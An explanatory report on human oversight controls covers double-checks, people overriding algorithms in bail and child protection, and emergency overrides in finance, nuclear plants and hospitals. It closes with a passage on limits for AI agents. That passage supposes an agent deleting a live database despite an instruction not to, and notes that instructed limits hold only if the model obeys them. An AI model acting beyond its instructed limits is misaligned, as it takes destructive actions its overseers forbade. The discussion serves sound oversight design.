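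The formula helps to judge whether a second review is worth the time. The share of all errors that only the second reviewer catches is (1 − c)·m(1 − m), or 8% when m is 0.2 and c is 0.5. Suppose the example company makes 10,000 payments a year, of which 100 are wrong. A second reviewer would catch eight errors that the first had missed. At five minutes per payment, this would take 833 hours, or about 104 hours for each error caught. That is far too long if a typical error is a €40 overpayment, but worthwhile if one of the eight would have sent €500,000 to a fraudster. Double-checking only the 500 largest payments would take 42 hours and still cover the errors that could cost the company most.

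Defenders of double-checking largely agree that organisations should be selective. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American charity, objected to the 2019 review because its conclusion might discourage hospitals from doing checks that they use properly. ISMP's *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* recommends "selective and proper use". ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* acknowledges that hospitals often misuse double-checks as a quick fix after a serious error. These defenders differ from Westbrook mainly over who should select the cases, which Westbrook would leave to nurses. The optional checks in Sydney had better results, which supports Westbrook's view, but a nurse who is confidently wrong will not ask for a second opinion.

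Requiring a second reviewer also causes delay. A nurse has to find and interrupt a colleague while the patient waits for pain relief or antibiotics, whereas a payment to a supplier can usually wait an hour. When waiting is dangerous and the action is reversible, it is better to review the action afterwards.

A second signature can also dilute responsibility. The monitoring experiments suggest countering this by telling reviewers that someone will assess their individual performance. The company could record what the clerk and the manager each checked, then tell each of them which errors they missed.

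Two people can also collude, but the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties*, a standard for state agencies, says this is much less likely than one person misbehaving alone. Suppose that two of a company's 100 employees would steal. If the system picks two people at random for each payment, the chance of picking both thieves is 1 in 4,950. But a dishonest clerk who can choose which manager to ask only has to find one who will collude, so the system should assign the reviewer.

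The hospital studies are also a limited guide to second review in general because they measured mistakes, while hospitals also use double-checks to stop staff from stealing drugs such as opioids. All 82 English hospital policies that Halligan and colleagues examined required double-checks for some or all controlled drugs. A second nurse who notices few wrong doses may still deter a colleague from stealing morphine, and a bank that dropped maker-checker because of the evidence on mistakes could expose itself to theft.

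### When a second review works

The second reviewer needs separate information, or at least has to reach an answer before seeing the first reviewer's. Of the 82 English policies, 63% required an independent double-check, but only 26% explained how to do one or why independence mattered. One policy that did explain required the second person to do the calculation themselves before confirming the first person's answer. In the example company, the manager could confirm new bank details by calling the supplier on a number from an old contract, not from the invoice.

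The reviewer must also have the authority to refuse, which is why Article 14(5) lists authority alongside competence and training. Formal authority may not be enough. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. A company can reduce this hesitation by having the reviewer enter a verdict before learning who prepared the payment, and by sending disagreements to someone outside the team.

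A reviewer should not be worse off for refusing a payment. A manager who blocks a good payment gets an angry call from the supplier the same day, while a bad payment may not come to light for months, if ever. The pressure to approve is even stronger if the manager's bonus depends on paying suppliers quickly. The company should leave refusals out of the bonus calculation and give credit for errors caught, including fake invoices it has planted. It should also stop the clerk from taking a refused payment to a more lenient manager.

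Finally, the number of reviews has to fit the time available. Across the 14 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, the reasons nurses did not follow double-checking rules included interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. If a proper check takes five minutes and the manager has an hour a day for it, the manager can review 12 payments. If 40 payments a day exceed the limit above which review is required, the manager has 90 seconds for each, which is too short to phone a supplier. Telling the manager to be more careful will not help, because 40 proper checks take three hours and 20 minutes. The company then needs more reviewers or a higher limit.

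## Are people right when they overrule a machine?

Lawmakers often assume that people improve decisions when they overrule a machine, as a credit officer does by approving a loan that the bank's scoring model rejected. Researchers have tested this assumption in courts, child protection and hospitals, with very different results. In one American city, most bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overruled. Child-protection staff elsewhere in the country seem to have done better than their algorithm would have done alone.

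### What the EU's AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applicants. Under paragraph 4, as given in the European Commission's annotated online text, *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and stop it. Under point (d), they must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. These duties start on the same postponed date as the two-person rule for biometric systems, except that AI in regulated products has until August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

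Point (b) adds that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides this bias into errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it. Complex tasks and time pressure make people more likely to over-rely on the machine.

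People also make the opposite mistake, which researchers call algorithm aversion. After seeing a tool make an error, they ignore the tool even if it is more accurate than they are. Paragraph 4 does not mention this. A credit officer who reversed every rejection after one bad experience would show no automation bias but might still lose the bank a lot of money.

The law therefore secures the power to override, but paragraph 4 does not require anyone to show that the overrides are better than the outputs they replace.

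### The outcome nobody sees

Bail decisions illustrate why that is hard to show. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many places, an algorithm estimates the risk that a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again.

Suppose the algorithm recommends releasing 20 defendants and the judge jails them all. People in jail cannot miss a court date, so the record looks the same whether two or 18 of them would have missed one. If the judge instead releases 20 people whom the algorithm would have jailed, every missed court date shows up in the record. A judge can therefore be blamed for releasing the wrong person, but will rarely learn that someone they jailed would have caused no trouble.

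Comparing judges' failure rates does not solve this, because a strict judge will usually have fewer failures simply by releasing fewer people. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at that judge's release rate

"Misconduct" here means missing court or being arrested again. A judge who releases 80% of defendants is compared with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm rates as safest. A positive Δ means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm has a Δ of zero, however many the judge releases.

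The researchers still needed to know what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges to shifts almost at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone, and their results show roughly what happens when a court jails nobody. The researchers drew a line through the results of all 62 judges and extended it to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for defendants below each risk score, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at each release rate. Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anything from no judge doing worse than the algorithm to 98% of them doing worse.

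### Bail judges against a points score

The study covered 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. A simple algorithm added up points for facts such as age and earlier convictions. Judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of its recommendations to detain one.

Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. About 69% (margin of error roughly 41% to 97%) did worse than if they had chosen at random whom to release. On average, the judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 300 extra incidents a year.

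A simpler comparison points the same way. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released everyone, the estimated rate would have been lower, at 14.7%. The people they jailed were therefore, if anything, less risky than the people they let go. (These figures imply a misconduct rate of about 9% for the jailed group, but an error of one point in the 14.7% would move that by about six points.)

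The judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates, so the researchers also weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The share of judges who did worse barely changed, at 91%. A more serious limitation is that these judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes. They had little chance to learn anything from the defendant, so judges who hold longer hearings might do better. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime because they depend partly on where the police patrol.

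The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, though the margin of error runs from none to about a fifth of the judges. They also tended to treat white and non-white defendants more equally. They overrode the algorithm about as often as their colleagues did, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. Years of experience did not predict which judges did better. Of eight characteristics tested, only a past career in law enforcement was linked to performance. Judges with that background were less likely to be in the better group, but with eight tests, one such link could easily be chance.

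The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by recent events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants. The misconduct rate did not measurably change.

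These differences lasted, with a correlation of 0.64 between a judge's performance in the first and second halves of their cases, after correction for statistical noise. But most of the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to determine which judges should keep the power to override.

### Overrides as disagreement, and as protection from blame

Kentucky's judges often overruled an algorithm, though that does not prove they were wrong. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk scores. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on research by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac estimates that following the recommendations in every case would have raised these defendants' release rate by 37 percentage points. The rate actually rose by four points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge overruled the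 recommendation about two-thirds of the time.

The change was larger at first. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 points within months, but that more than half of that gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Stevenson told the outlet that judges were returning to their old ways.

A judge can accept that a defendant has a 10% chance of missing court and still think that 10% is too high. That judge disagrees with the state's policy, not the algorithm's prediction, and data on misconduct can't settle that disagreement. The Kentucky figures show how far the judges departed from the policy, but not whether they were better or worse at judging risk.

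Evidence from Kentucky also helps explain why judges sometimes follow recommendations. Judges there could already see risk scores before the June 2011 change, and the state calculated the scores in the same way afterwards. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) used this to separate the effect of the recommendation from that of the prediction. One method compared cases just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk, before and after the change. For these cases, the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, although judges hardly needed a score to see that these people were low-risk.

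Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the judge's liability. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with whoever designed it. This fits Stevenson's findings, because judges can change their practice a lot and still be far from what the policy recommends.

Other research also suggests judges use scores to manage pressure. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used the scores strategically to handle tensions in their work. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and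 misconduct by defendants changed little. Voters' scrutiny did not improve the decisions, perhaps because voters hear about released defendants who commit crimes but not about jailed defendants who would have been harmless.

Overrides can also bring back biases that a score was supposed to limit. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Albright in which Kentucky judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

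### Child-protection staff and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an experiment that would have been unethical to run on purpose. Hotline staff there decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the family. If a child's predicted risk of removal from the home scores 18 or more, staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

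For a time, the fault fed the tool wrong data, often zeros where the family had a history, so some scores were too low and others too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 referrals and compared the correct scores with the scores staff had seen and what they had done.

When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the others. The findings supported these choices, as investigators accepted more than half of the underscored families they investigated for services, compared with 15% of the rest. Staff also declined to investigate 43% of the cases that the tool marked as mandatory by mistake, compared with 34% of all the cases it marked as mandatory. Below the highest scores, though, they were much worse at spotting scores that were too high.

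This shows that people can compensate for faulty data, but not that they can beat a working model, because their decisions were judged against the score the model should have shown. Staff may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. They could have read the records, reached their own view and given the score little weight. Either way, the fault did less damage than it would have if the tool had made the decisions.

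The staff had two advantages. They could look up the family's correct history in the same database that the tool was misreading, and they had learned the job before the tool arrived. Staff who have always worked with a score might be less able to do without it.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. For a randomly selected share of 4,681 referrals, teams of about five social workers could consult a risk score before deciding whether to investigate. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams did not investigate more families overall. Hospitals record injuries whether or not anyone has investigated the family, so the researchers could also track injuries among children whose cases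 the teams had turned down.

The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have done alone, and that forcing them to investigate every high-scoring family would not have helped. These estimates are weaker evidence than the trial itself, because no group of families had their cases decided by the algorithm alone, which would have been legally and practically impossible.

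One possible reason is that the score predicted how much danger a child was in, while the teams had to judge whether an investigation would help. If social workers visited a high-risk family last week, another visit may add little. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to recent changes in a family, which the score did not capture.

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a second randomised evaluation, with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score directed more services and foster placements to the children at highest predicted risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Because the comparison was with supervisors who had no score, the result supports giving people a score and the freedom to depart from it, but cannot show whether they were right when they did depart from it.

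### How good is "68% appropriate"?

Doctors override drug warnings far more often than the bail judges overrode their algorithm, and reviewers usually judge most of these overrides reasonable. Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the sampled overrides appropriate in the study of Boston prescribers whose stated reasons often proved untrue, compared with 79% in Riyadh.

The other overrides in Boston could have caused serious harm. Of the 158 that the researchers judged inappropriate, 34 raised the patient's risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous drug reaction, and 26 raised the risk of heart damage. More than a quarter could have led to a sharp fall in blood pressure.

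A figure like 68% does not show that doctors can tell good warnings from bad ones. Suppose software issues 1,000 warnings, of which 700 are needless, and two doctors each override 600 of them. One picks at random and the other knows the patients well:

| | Overrides at random | Knows the patients |
|---|---|---|
| Needless warnings overridden | 420 | 570 |
| Correct warnings overridden | 180 | 30 |
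| Share of overrides that were appropriate | 70% | 95% |
| Correct warnings heeded, of 300 | 120 | 270 |

The doctor who overrides at random scores 70% because 70% of the warnings were needless. Judging the Boston prescribers requires knowing what share of all the warnings deserved overriding, but the researchers reviewed only the overrides. The practices had screened out many unimportant warnings beforehand, so the prescribers may well have done better than chance, but the figure alone is not enough to show this.

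Reviewing only overrides also misses cases of automation bias, where a prescriber may have given up a useful drug because of a needless warning. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors use warnings well should therefore review a sample of accepted warnings too. It should also follow what happened to the patients, because an expert who calls an override "appropriate" judges the decision from the file.

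### When overrides help

People can improve on a machine's decision if they have relevant information that it lacks. The credit officer had a signed sales contract, and a doctor may know that a patient has taken two drugs together for years without trouble. But extra information can mislead. The weaker bail judges had the same reports as the better ones and drew the wrong conclusions from them. Angelova and colleagues also cite research on hiring in which managers who often overrode an algorithm's recommendations hired worse employees.

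Whether people are right to overrule a machine also depends on whether they can see its error. If a score treats a family with a long history as unknown to the authorities, anyone who opens the file can see the mistake. But nobody can tell by looking that a forecast of 12% should have been 20%, and one defendant's later behaviour cannot prove the forecast wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that people are generally worse than statistical models at forecasts of this kind.

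Finally, people need to learn how their overrides turned out, as a company usually does when it releases a fraudulent payment. Bail judges get no feedback about the defendants they jail, which may explain why the more experienced judges in the mid-Atlantic city did no better than the others.

How much overrides help also depends on the machine. Let e be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, d the share of those errors that a person corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that the person wrongly overturns. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the person improves this share of all decisions:

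e·d − (1 − e)·f

Suppose a credit officer corrects half of a model's errors (d = 0.5) and overturns 5% of its correct decisions (f = 0.05). If the model is wrong in 10% of cases, then out of 1,000 decisions the officer corrects 50 and spoils 45, a net gain of five. If the bank buys a better model that is wrong in only 4% of cases, the same officer corrects 20 and spoils 48, a net loss of 28. The officer's rates are the same, but there are fewer errors to correct. With these values of d and f, overriding reduces the total number of errors only if the model is wrong in more than about 9% of cases.

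This is a reason to treat the studies above as evidence about older tools rather than current AI. The bail judges were overruling a points score, Grimon and Mills tested a form of regression, and none of the studies involved a modern language model. A model that can read the whole loan file, including the sales contract, leaves the officer with less to add, so d may fall along with e. Its written explanations could help the officer find a mistake or make a mistake more convincing. De-Arteaga and colleagues raised the same doubt about the Allegheny tool, which showed staff only a number. An explanation might have revealed the fault, or it might have discouraged staff from opening the records. A bank that replaces its scoring model should therefore measure its officers' overrides again.

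### Does a human check excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. Green (2021) examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found that they rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.

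If a city buys a poor risk score, the vendor can point out that judges make the final decision, and the judges can say that they relied on the score. Green cites the 2016 *Loomis* case, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing, partly because they would keep their discretion. The bail studies give some reason to doubt that discretion is much of a safeguard. Green does not expect better-designed oversight to solve the problem either. He told the Financial Times that overseers often have too many cases and too little time, according to the Ford School's summary of the interview, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

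Green proposes that governments regulate institutions instead of relying on individual overseers. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

The best reply to Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms comes from child protection. Full automation in Allegheny County would have meant that the faulty scores determined which children got a visit. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, staff who were free to ignore the score used it to protect children better. Green's claim is therefore too general. Article 14 also treats oversight as only one safeguard, for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. There are reasons besides accuracy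 to let people override an algorithm. Someone facing jail has a claim to be heard by a person who can change the outcome, even if that person predicts less accurately than the algorithm.

This reply doesn't undermine Green's remedy, since a randomised trial is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. His criticism also applies to Article 14(4), which a provider can satisfy by making overrides possible, whether or not they do any good. The mid-Atlantic city had used risk scores for over a decade and let its judges override them freely. Three economists needed an unusual method to discover that most of the judges were making the results worse.

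Many organisations could collect such evidence more easily. A bank that already tracks how overridden loans perform could approve a few small loans, chosen at random, that both the model and the officer would refuse. Some borrowers would default, but the bank would learn how many of the people it normally turns away would repay. A court cannot experiment with defendants so freely, but if it assigns judges to cases at random and keeps the results, it can repeat the study by Angelova and colleagues.

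## How can a control be lifted in an emergency without staying open?

A control that nobody can override will eventually stop an action someone urgently needs. A randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals measured this harm for a block on prescribing two drugs together.

### A block that delayed treatment

Warfarin thins the blood, and patients who take it with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both drugs, but some clinicians kept ordering them together. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a stronger measure that their team tested.

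From August 2006, the ordering software blocked half of nearly 2,000 clinicians from ordering the second drug. A pop-up stated that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could get past the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. Penn Medicine, the university health system behind the trial, calls this a "nearly hard stop" because getting past it was deliberately inconvenient. Pharmacists continued to phone the other clinicians.

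The researchers counted a block as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 blocks (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 cases (13.5%) in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians, the block cut the odds of a repeat order by 88% (95% confidence interval 67% to 95.5%).

The hospitals' ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the block group had gone without drugs they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, another, who was critically ill, did not get preventive treatment, and two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. None of the four was harmed, but the blocks had involved only 52 patients. The board had at first questioned whether the trial was ethical because it was so sure the block would work that it did not want to deny it to the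 comparison group.

The researchers found the delays only because they checked for them separately every month. Under their main measure, a clinician who gave up on a drug and prescribed it again three days later would have counted as a success.

The instructions for getting past the block may have contributed to the delays. The pop-up gave instructions for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic, but for clinicians who wanted to start warfarin, it said to stop the antibiotic first. Some patients need both drugs, which may help explain why two of the four delays involved warfarin.

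The trial did not measure how much bleeding the block prevented, so it cannot show whether the block did more harm than good. Strom later said that such blocks should be used "extremely judiciously", according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. Strom gave the example of prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman. No patient needs that combination urgently, so a hard block does little harm. Where people may need the blocked action urgently, the organisation has to prepare emergency access.

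### One night with the payment limit lifted

When the flood closes the example company's factory, the duty manager opens the sealed account to pay for pumps and repairs. Most of the safeguards for this have to be in place before the flood.

The company first has to decide what counts as an emergency. It might require that the site is closed or in danger and that neither finance manager has answered the phone for 30 minutes. An auditor can check both facts later, whereas a condition like "urgent business need" would cover almost anything. Writing the conditions in advance also helps the duty manager resist a fraudster who calls at night and insists that a payment cannot wait.

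The company also has to name a role that may open the account. In this example, that role is the duty manager on that week's rota, so someone can still open the account if one person is ill. The clerk who enters payments cannot open it.

As soon as the duty manager lifts the control, and before any money leaves the account, the system alerts the finance director, the chair of the board and the bank. If a thief has lifted the control, one of them can have the account frozen. The duty manager must not be able to switch off these alerts.

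The account holds €300,000 and can pay only firms that hire out pumps or do repairs. The log, the name check and the check for duplicate invoices all stay on. If someone deceives the duty manager, the company can lose at most €300,000.

The account closes automatically at eight in the morning. If the flood continues, someone who can now be reached should approve a second night. If the company has three such nights a year and the account is open for 12 hours each time, it is open for 36 hours in total, or 0.4% of the year. If someone had to remember to close it, and one of those openings went unnoticed for 60 days, the total would be 1,464 hours, or 17% of the year.

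Closing the account does not prove that the ordinary limit is working again. The duty manager may have scheduled a payment for the following week, or changed a setting to get an invoice through. In the morning, someone should cancel any scheduled payments, change the account's password, and enter a dummy payment of €60,000 to see whether the system blocks it.

Within a few days, an auditor who took no part in the decision reviews what happened, using the same fields as for any other override. The auditor checks that the pumps arrived and that each payment had to go out that night. The auditor should also ask why neither finance manager could be reached, because a better rota might make the next opening unnecessary.

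### Nuclear plants, refineries and patient records

A US nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which limit how the plant may operate. Rule 10 CFR 50.54(x) lets the plant depart from them in an emergency when it must act immediately to protect the public. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* explains that the plant does not need the regulator's permission first.

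eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* contains a parallel rule for plants licensed under a newer part of the regulations. The action must be reasonable, and there must be no "immediately apparent" alternative within the licence that would protect the public adequately. That wording protects staff who miss an alternative that an engineer finds a week later.

Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator or someone of higher rank must approve the action beforehand, according to NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification*. The senior operator works for the plant, so in an emergency the licence is only a soft block, which the plant itself can lift. Separate rules require the plant to report what it did.

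The NRC has another procedure for problems that are not emergencies. If following a specification would force a shutdown with no safety benefit, a plant can ask the NRC not to enforce it for a time. Without this procedure, a plant facing an expensive shutdown would have more reason to call its problem an emergency.

Refineries and chemical plants have automatic systems that shut down equipment if, for example, the pressure in a tank gets too high. Technicians sometimes have to bypass such a system to test or replace a sensor while the plant keeps running. This work is usually planned, so the main international standard, IEC 61511, can require more preparation than the nuclear rule does.

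The clauses quoted by Instrumentation Tools, an engineering website, allow the plant to keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that "compensating measures" reduce the risk enough. If the bypassed device is a pressure sensor, the measure might be an operator who watches a second gauge and is ready to stop the process by hand, so bypasses should leave alarms and manual shutdown working. Every bypass needs authorisation, an indication that it is active, and a log entry. Operators must also know the maximum time it may last.

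The standard does not require the system to enforce that time limit. *A bypass by any name is risky* quotes a note that only suggests considering enforced time limits and a cap on simultaneous bypasses. Its author, Elliott, works for Schneider Electric, which sells software for managing bypasses. One feature of the software prevents an operator from removing a bypass while the process is in a condition that could trigger a shutdown. This avoids accidental shutdowns, for instance when a newly fitted sensor gives a false reading. But if the reading is correct, the feature keeps the control lifted when the plant most needs that control, so someone should check a second gauge before letting the bypass continue.

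The equivalent for computer systems is NIST's audited override, control AC-3(10), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Audited Override Of Access Control Mechanisms*. A hospital might use it for patient records. Suppose an unconscious patient arrives at night, and the doctor cannot open the file because the patient belongs to another clinic. The doctor chooses emergency access, enters a reason, and learns that the patient is allergic to penicillin.

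The hospital could open only that patient's file and close it after 12 hours, with a warning beforehand so that access does not end in the middle of treatment. Expiry offers less protection here than it does for payments, because a doctor who opens a neighbour's file out of curiosity will still know the diagnosis after access ends. The hospital therefore depends mainly on the doctor expecting someone from the privacy office to review the access and ask whether the doctor was treating that patient.

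| | Nuclear licence, 50.54(x) and (y) | Industrial bypass, IEC 61511 | Audited override, AC-3(10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Immediate need to protect the public, with no adequate alternative apparent | Hazard analysis finds the compensating measures adequate | Set by each organisation |
| Who may approve or use it | Senior operator or someone more senior | Authorised staff, with keys or passwords | Roles set by each organisation |
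| Who learns of it | NRC, under separate reporting rules | Operators, through an indicator and a log | Whoever reads the audit record |
| What stays in force | Everything the action does not need to breach | Alarms and manual shutdown | Not specified |
| Time limit | None stated | Maximum time required, automatic enforcement optional | None stated |

An organisation that followed only the wording of AC-3(10) would log its emergencies but might never close the access. It would have to add a time limit and a narrow scope itself, much as the EU's trading rules limit the release of a blocked order to one specific trade.

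### How the emergency route becomes the ordinary one

The emergency override on hospital medicine cabinets can become routine. A nurse normally picks from the drugs a pharmacist has approved for the patient. The override, meant for urgent cases, opens a longer list.

On 26 December 2017, Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, needed a sedative called Versed before a scan. ISMP's *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider* describes what happened, based on a federal inspection report. The nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed "VE" into the drug cabinet and found nothing, because the cabinet searched by generic name and Versed's is midazolam. Vaught chose the override, typed "VE" again and took the first drug on the list, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those used for breathing. Vaught injected it and left without monitoring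 Murphey, who died the next day.

According to the inspectors, a pharmacist approved the sedative at 2:49 pm, and Vaught used the override at 2:59 pm. She therefore used an override meant for skipping the pharmacist's review to get around trouble finding the drug.

Prosecutors called the override reckless. Vaught overlooked or bypassed at least five warnings that the drug caused paralysis, according to court documents cited in KFF Health News' *As a Nurse Faces Prison for a Deadly Error, Her Colleagues Worry*. She also failed to notice that the drug was a powder, although Versed is a liquid, and that its cap read "Warning: Paralyzing Agent". A spokesman for the district attorney argued that "there were safeguards in place that were overridden", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Safeguards overridden in Vanderbilt nurse's medication error*.

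Vaught admitted the mistake but told the state nursing board, "Overriding was something we did as part of our practice every day." Vaught testified that Murphey's care alone had required at least 20 overrides in three days, and said the hospital had told nurses to use overrides to get around delays caused by an upgrade of its records system. Vanderbilt has neither confirmed nor denied that overrides were so common. But a former Vanderbilt nurse, called by the prosecution, testified that all the nurses there had faced delays at the cabinets and could use overrides to avoid them, according to KFF Health News' *In Nurse's Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears 'Heavy' Responsibility*. A University of Florida case summary (2022) notes that the hospital's medication safety officer also testified about technical problems with the cabinets.

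Critics of the prosecution blamed the system. Terry Fairbanks, a healthcare safety expert, argued that frequent overrides are the fault of a system's design, not of the people who override it, according to Relias Media's *Healthcare Leaders Discuss How to Elevate Safety Science*. A state investigator testified that the health department had found Vanderbilt bore a "heavy burden of responsibility", though the department did not penalise it. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, and she received three years' probation, according to EBSCO's *RaDonda Vaught homicide case*.

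Both accounts fit the evidence. If nurses overrode the cabinet many times a day, a red box stating that overrides were for urgent orders would have meant little to them. But routine overrides do not explain why Vaught never read the name on the vial. The critics' account is more useful for designing a cabinet, because other nurses will also be distracted, as Vaught was by a conversation with a trainee.

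Removing every dangerous drug from the override list would not solve the problem, because doctors may need a paralysing drug at once to put a breathing tube into a patient. ISMP gives this reason for disagreeing with a lawyer for nurses, who told KFF Health News that nobody should ever be able to get vecuronium by override. Vanderbilt took vecuronium off the list, but when inspectors visited in November 2018, staff could still get a similar drug, rocuronium, by override for emergency breathing tubes. ISMP recommends keeping such drugs in a sealed kit and having a second person check certain drugs as the nurse takes them out. It also wants cabinets to require more letters in a search. "VE" matches both Versed and vecuronium, but typing "VERSE" would have ruled out vecuronium.

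### How often staff use emergency access, and who checks

In May 2019, federal inspectors found that nurses at a hospital in Colusa, California, had made 204 overrides in seven days, for 31 patients. All 664 drugs in the hospital's four cabinets were available by override, not just those a patient might need in a crisis.

One reason was that pharmacists took up to 55 hours to review an order. But for seven of the nine patients whose overrides the inspectors examined in detail, nurses had used the override even after a pharmacist had approved the drug. In one case, a nurse gave liquid morphine to a patient whose prescription was for slow-release capsules.

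The hospital's policy called for audits of overrides, but its managers told the inspectors that nobody tracked them. A proper review would have been difficult anyway, because at 29 overrides a day, a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need almost five hours daily. The example company's auditor has three openings a year to review and can spend a day on each.

Colusa may be an extreme case, because inspectors were recording the hospital's failings. Vaught's figure of 20 overrides comes from a defendant's testimony. Neither shows how often hospitals in general use overrides. ISMP recommends that every hospital track its own overrides by checking them daily for a matching order and comparing monthly totals by drug, user and location.

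### Telling an emergency route from a standing gap

An organisation can test an emergency route by asking whether ordinary work would continue if the route were closed for a week in which nothing went wrong. If so, the route is probably for emergencies; otherwise, it is a standing gap in the control. According to Vaught, Vanderbilt's cabinets failed this test in 2017 because nurses could not get even a bag of fluids without an override. The company's sealed account passes because nobody needs it to pay the usual suppliers.

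An independent reviewer can run the test without closing anything, by checking whether each use in the past three months met the written conditions and whether the ordinary route would have been too slow. The overrides in Colusa that followed a pharmacist's approval would fail the second check.

If many uses fail, the organisation should fix the ordinary route before it restricts the emergency one. A hospital that locked its cabinets while pharmacists took 55 hours to review orders would delay treatment for far more patients than the Philadelphia trial did. It could instead hire more pharmacists and let nurses take low-risk items, such as plain fluids, without an override. The remaining overrides would be few enough for someone to review.

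Low use does not prove that the route works, because staff may have found it too slow and started sharing a manager's password instead. The company can test the route with a yearly drill. The duty manager opens the account without warning, pays €1 to a supplier, and leaves the account open. The auditor then checks who received the alarm, how soon anyone responded, and whether the account had closed by eight the next morning.

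## Where do the limits on an AI agent have to sit?

The payment system closes the example company's emergency account at eight in the morning, whether or not the duty manager remembers. A note asking the duty manager to stop paying at eight would be a weaker limit. Companies can likewise either tell an AI agent what not to do or set up their systems so that the agent cannot do it.

### Instructed and enforced limits

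An instructed limit is a sentence, such as "never delete the live database", that a developer or user puts in the text the agent works from. The model behind the agent processes this sentence along with the task, the files it has opened and any error messages, then generates the next action. Nothing outside the model checks that action against the sentence, so the limit holds only if the model follows it.

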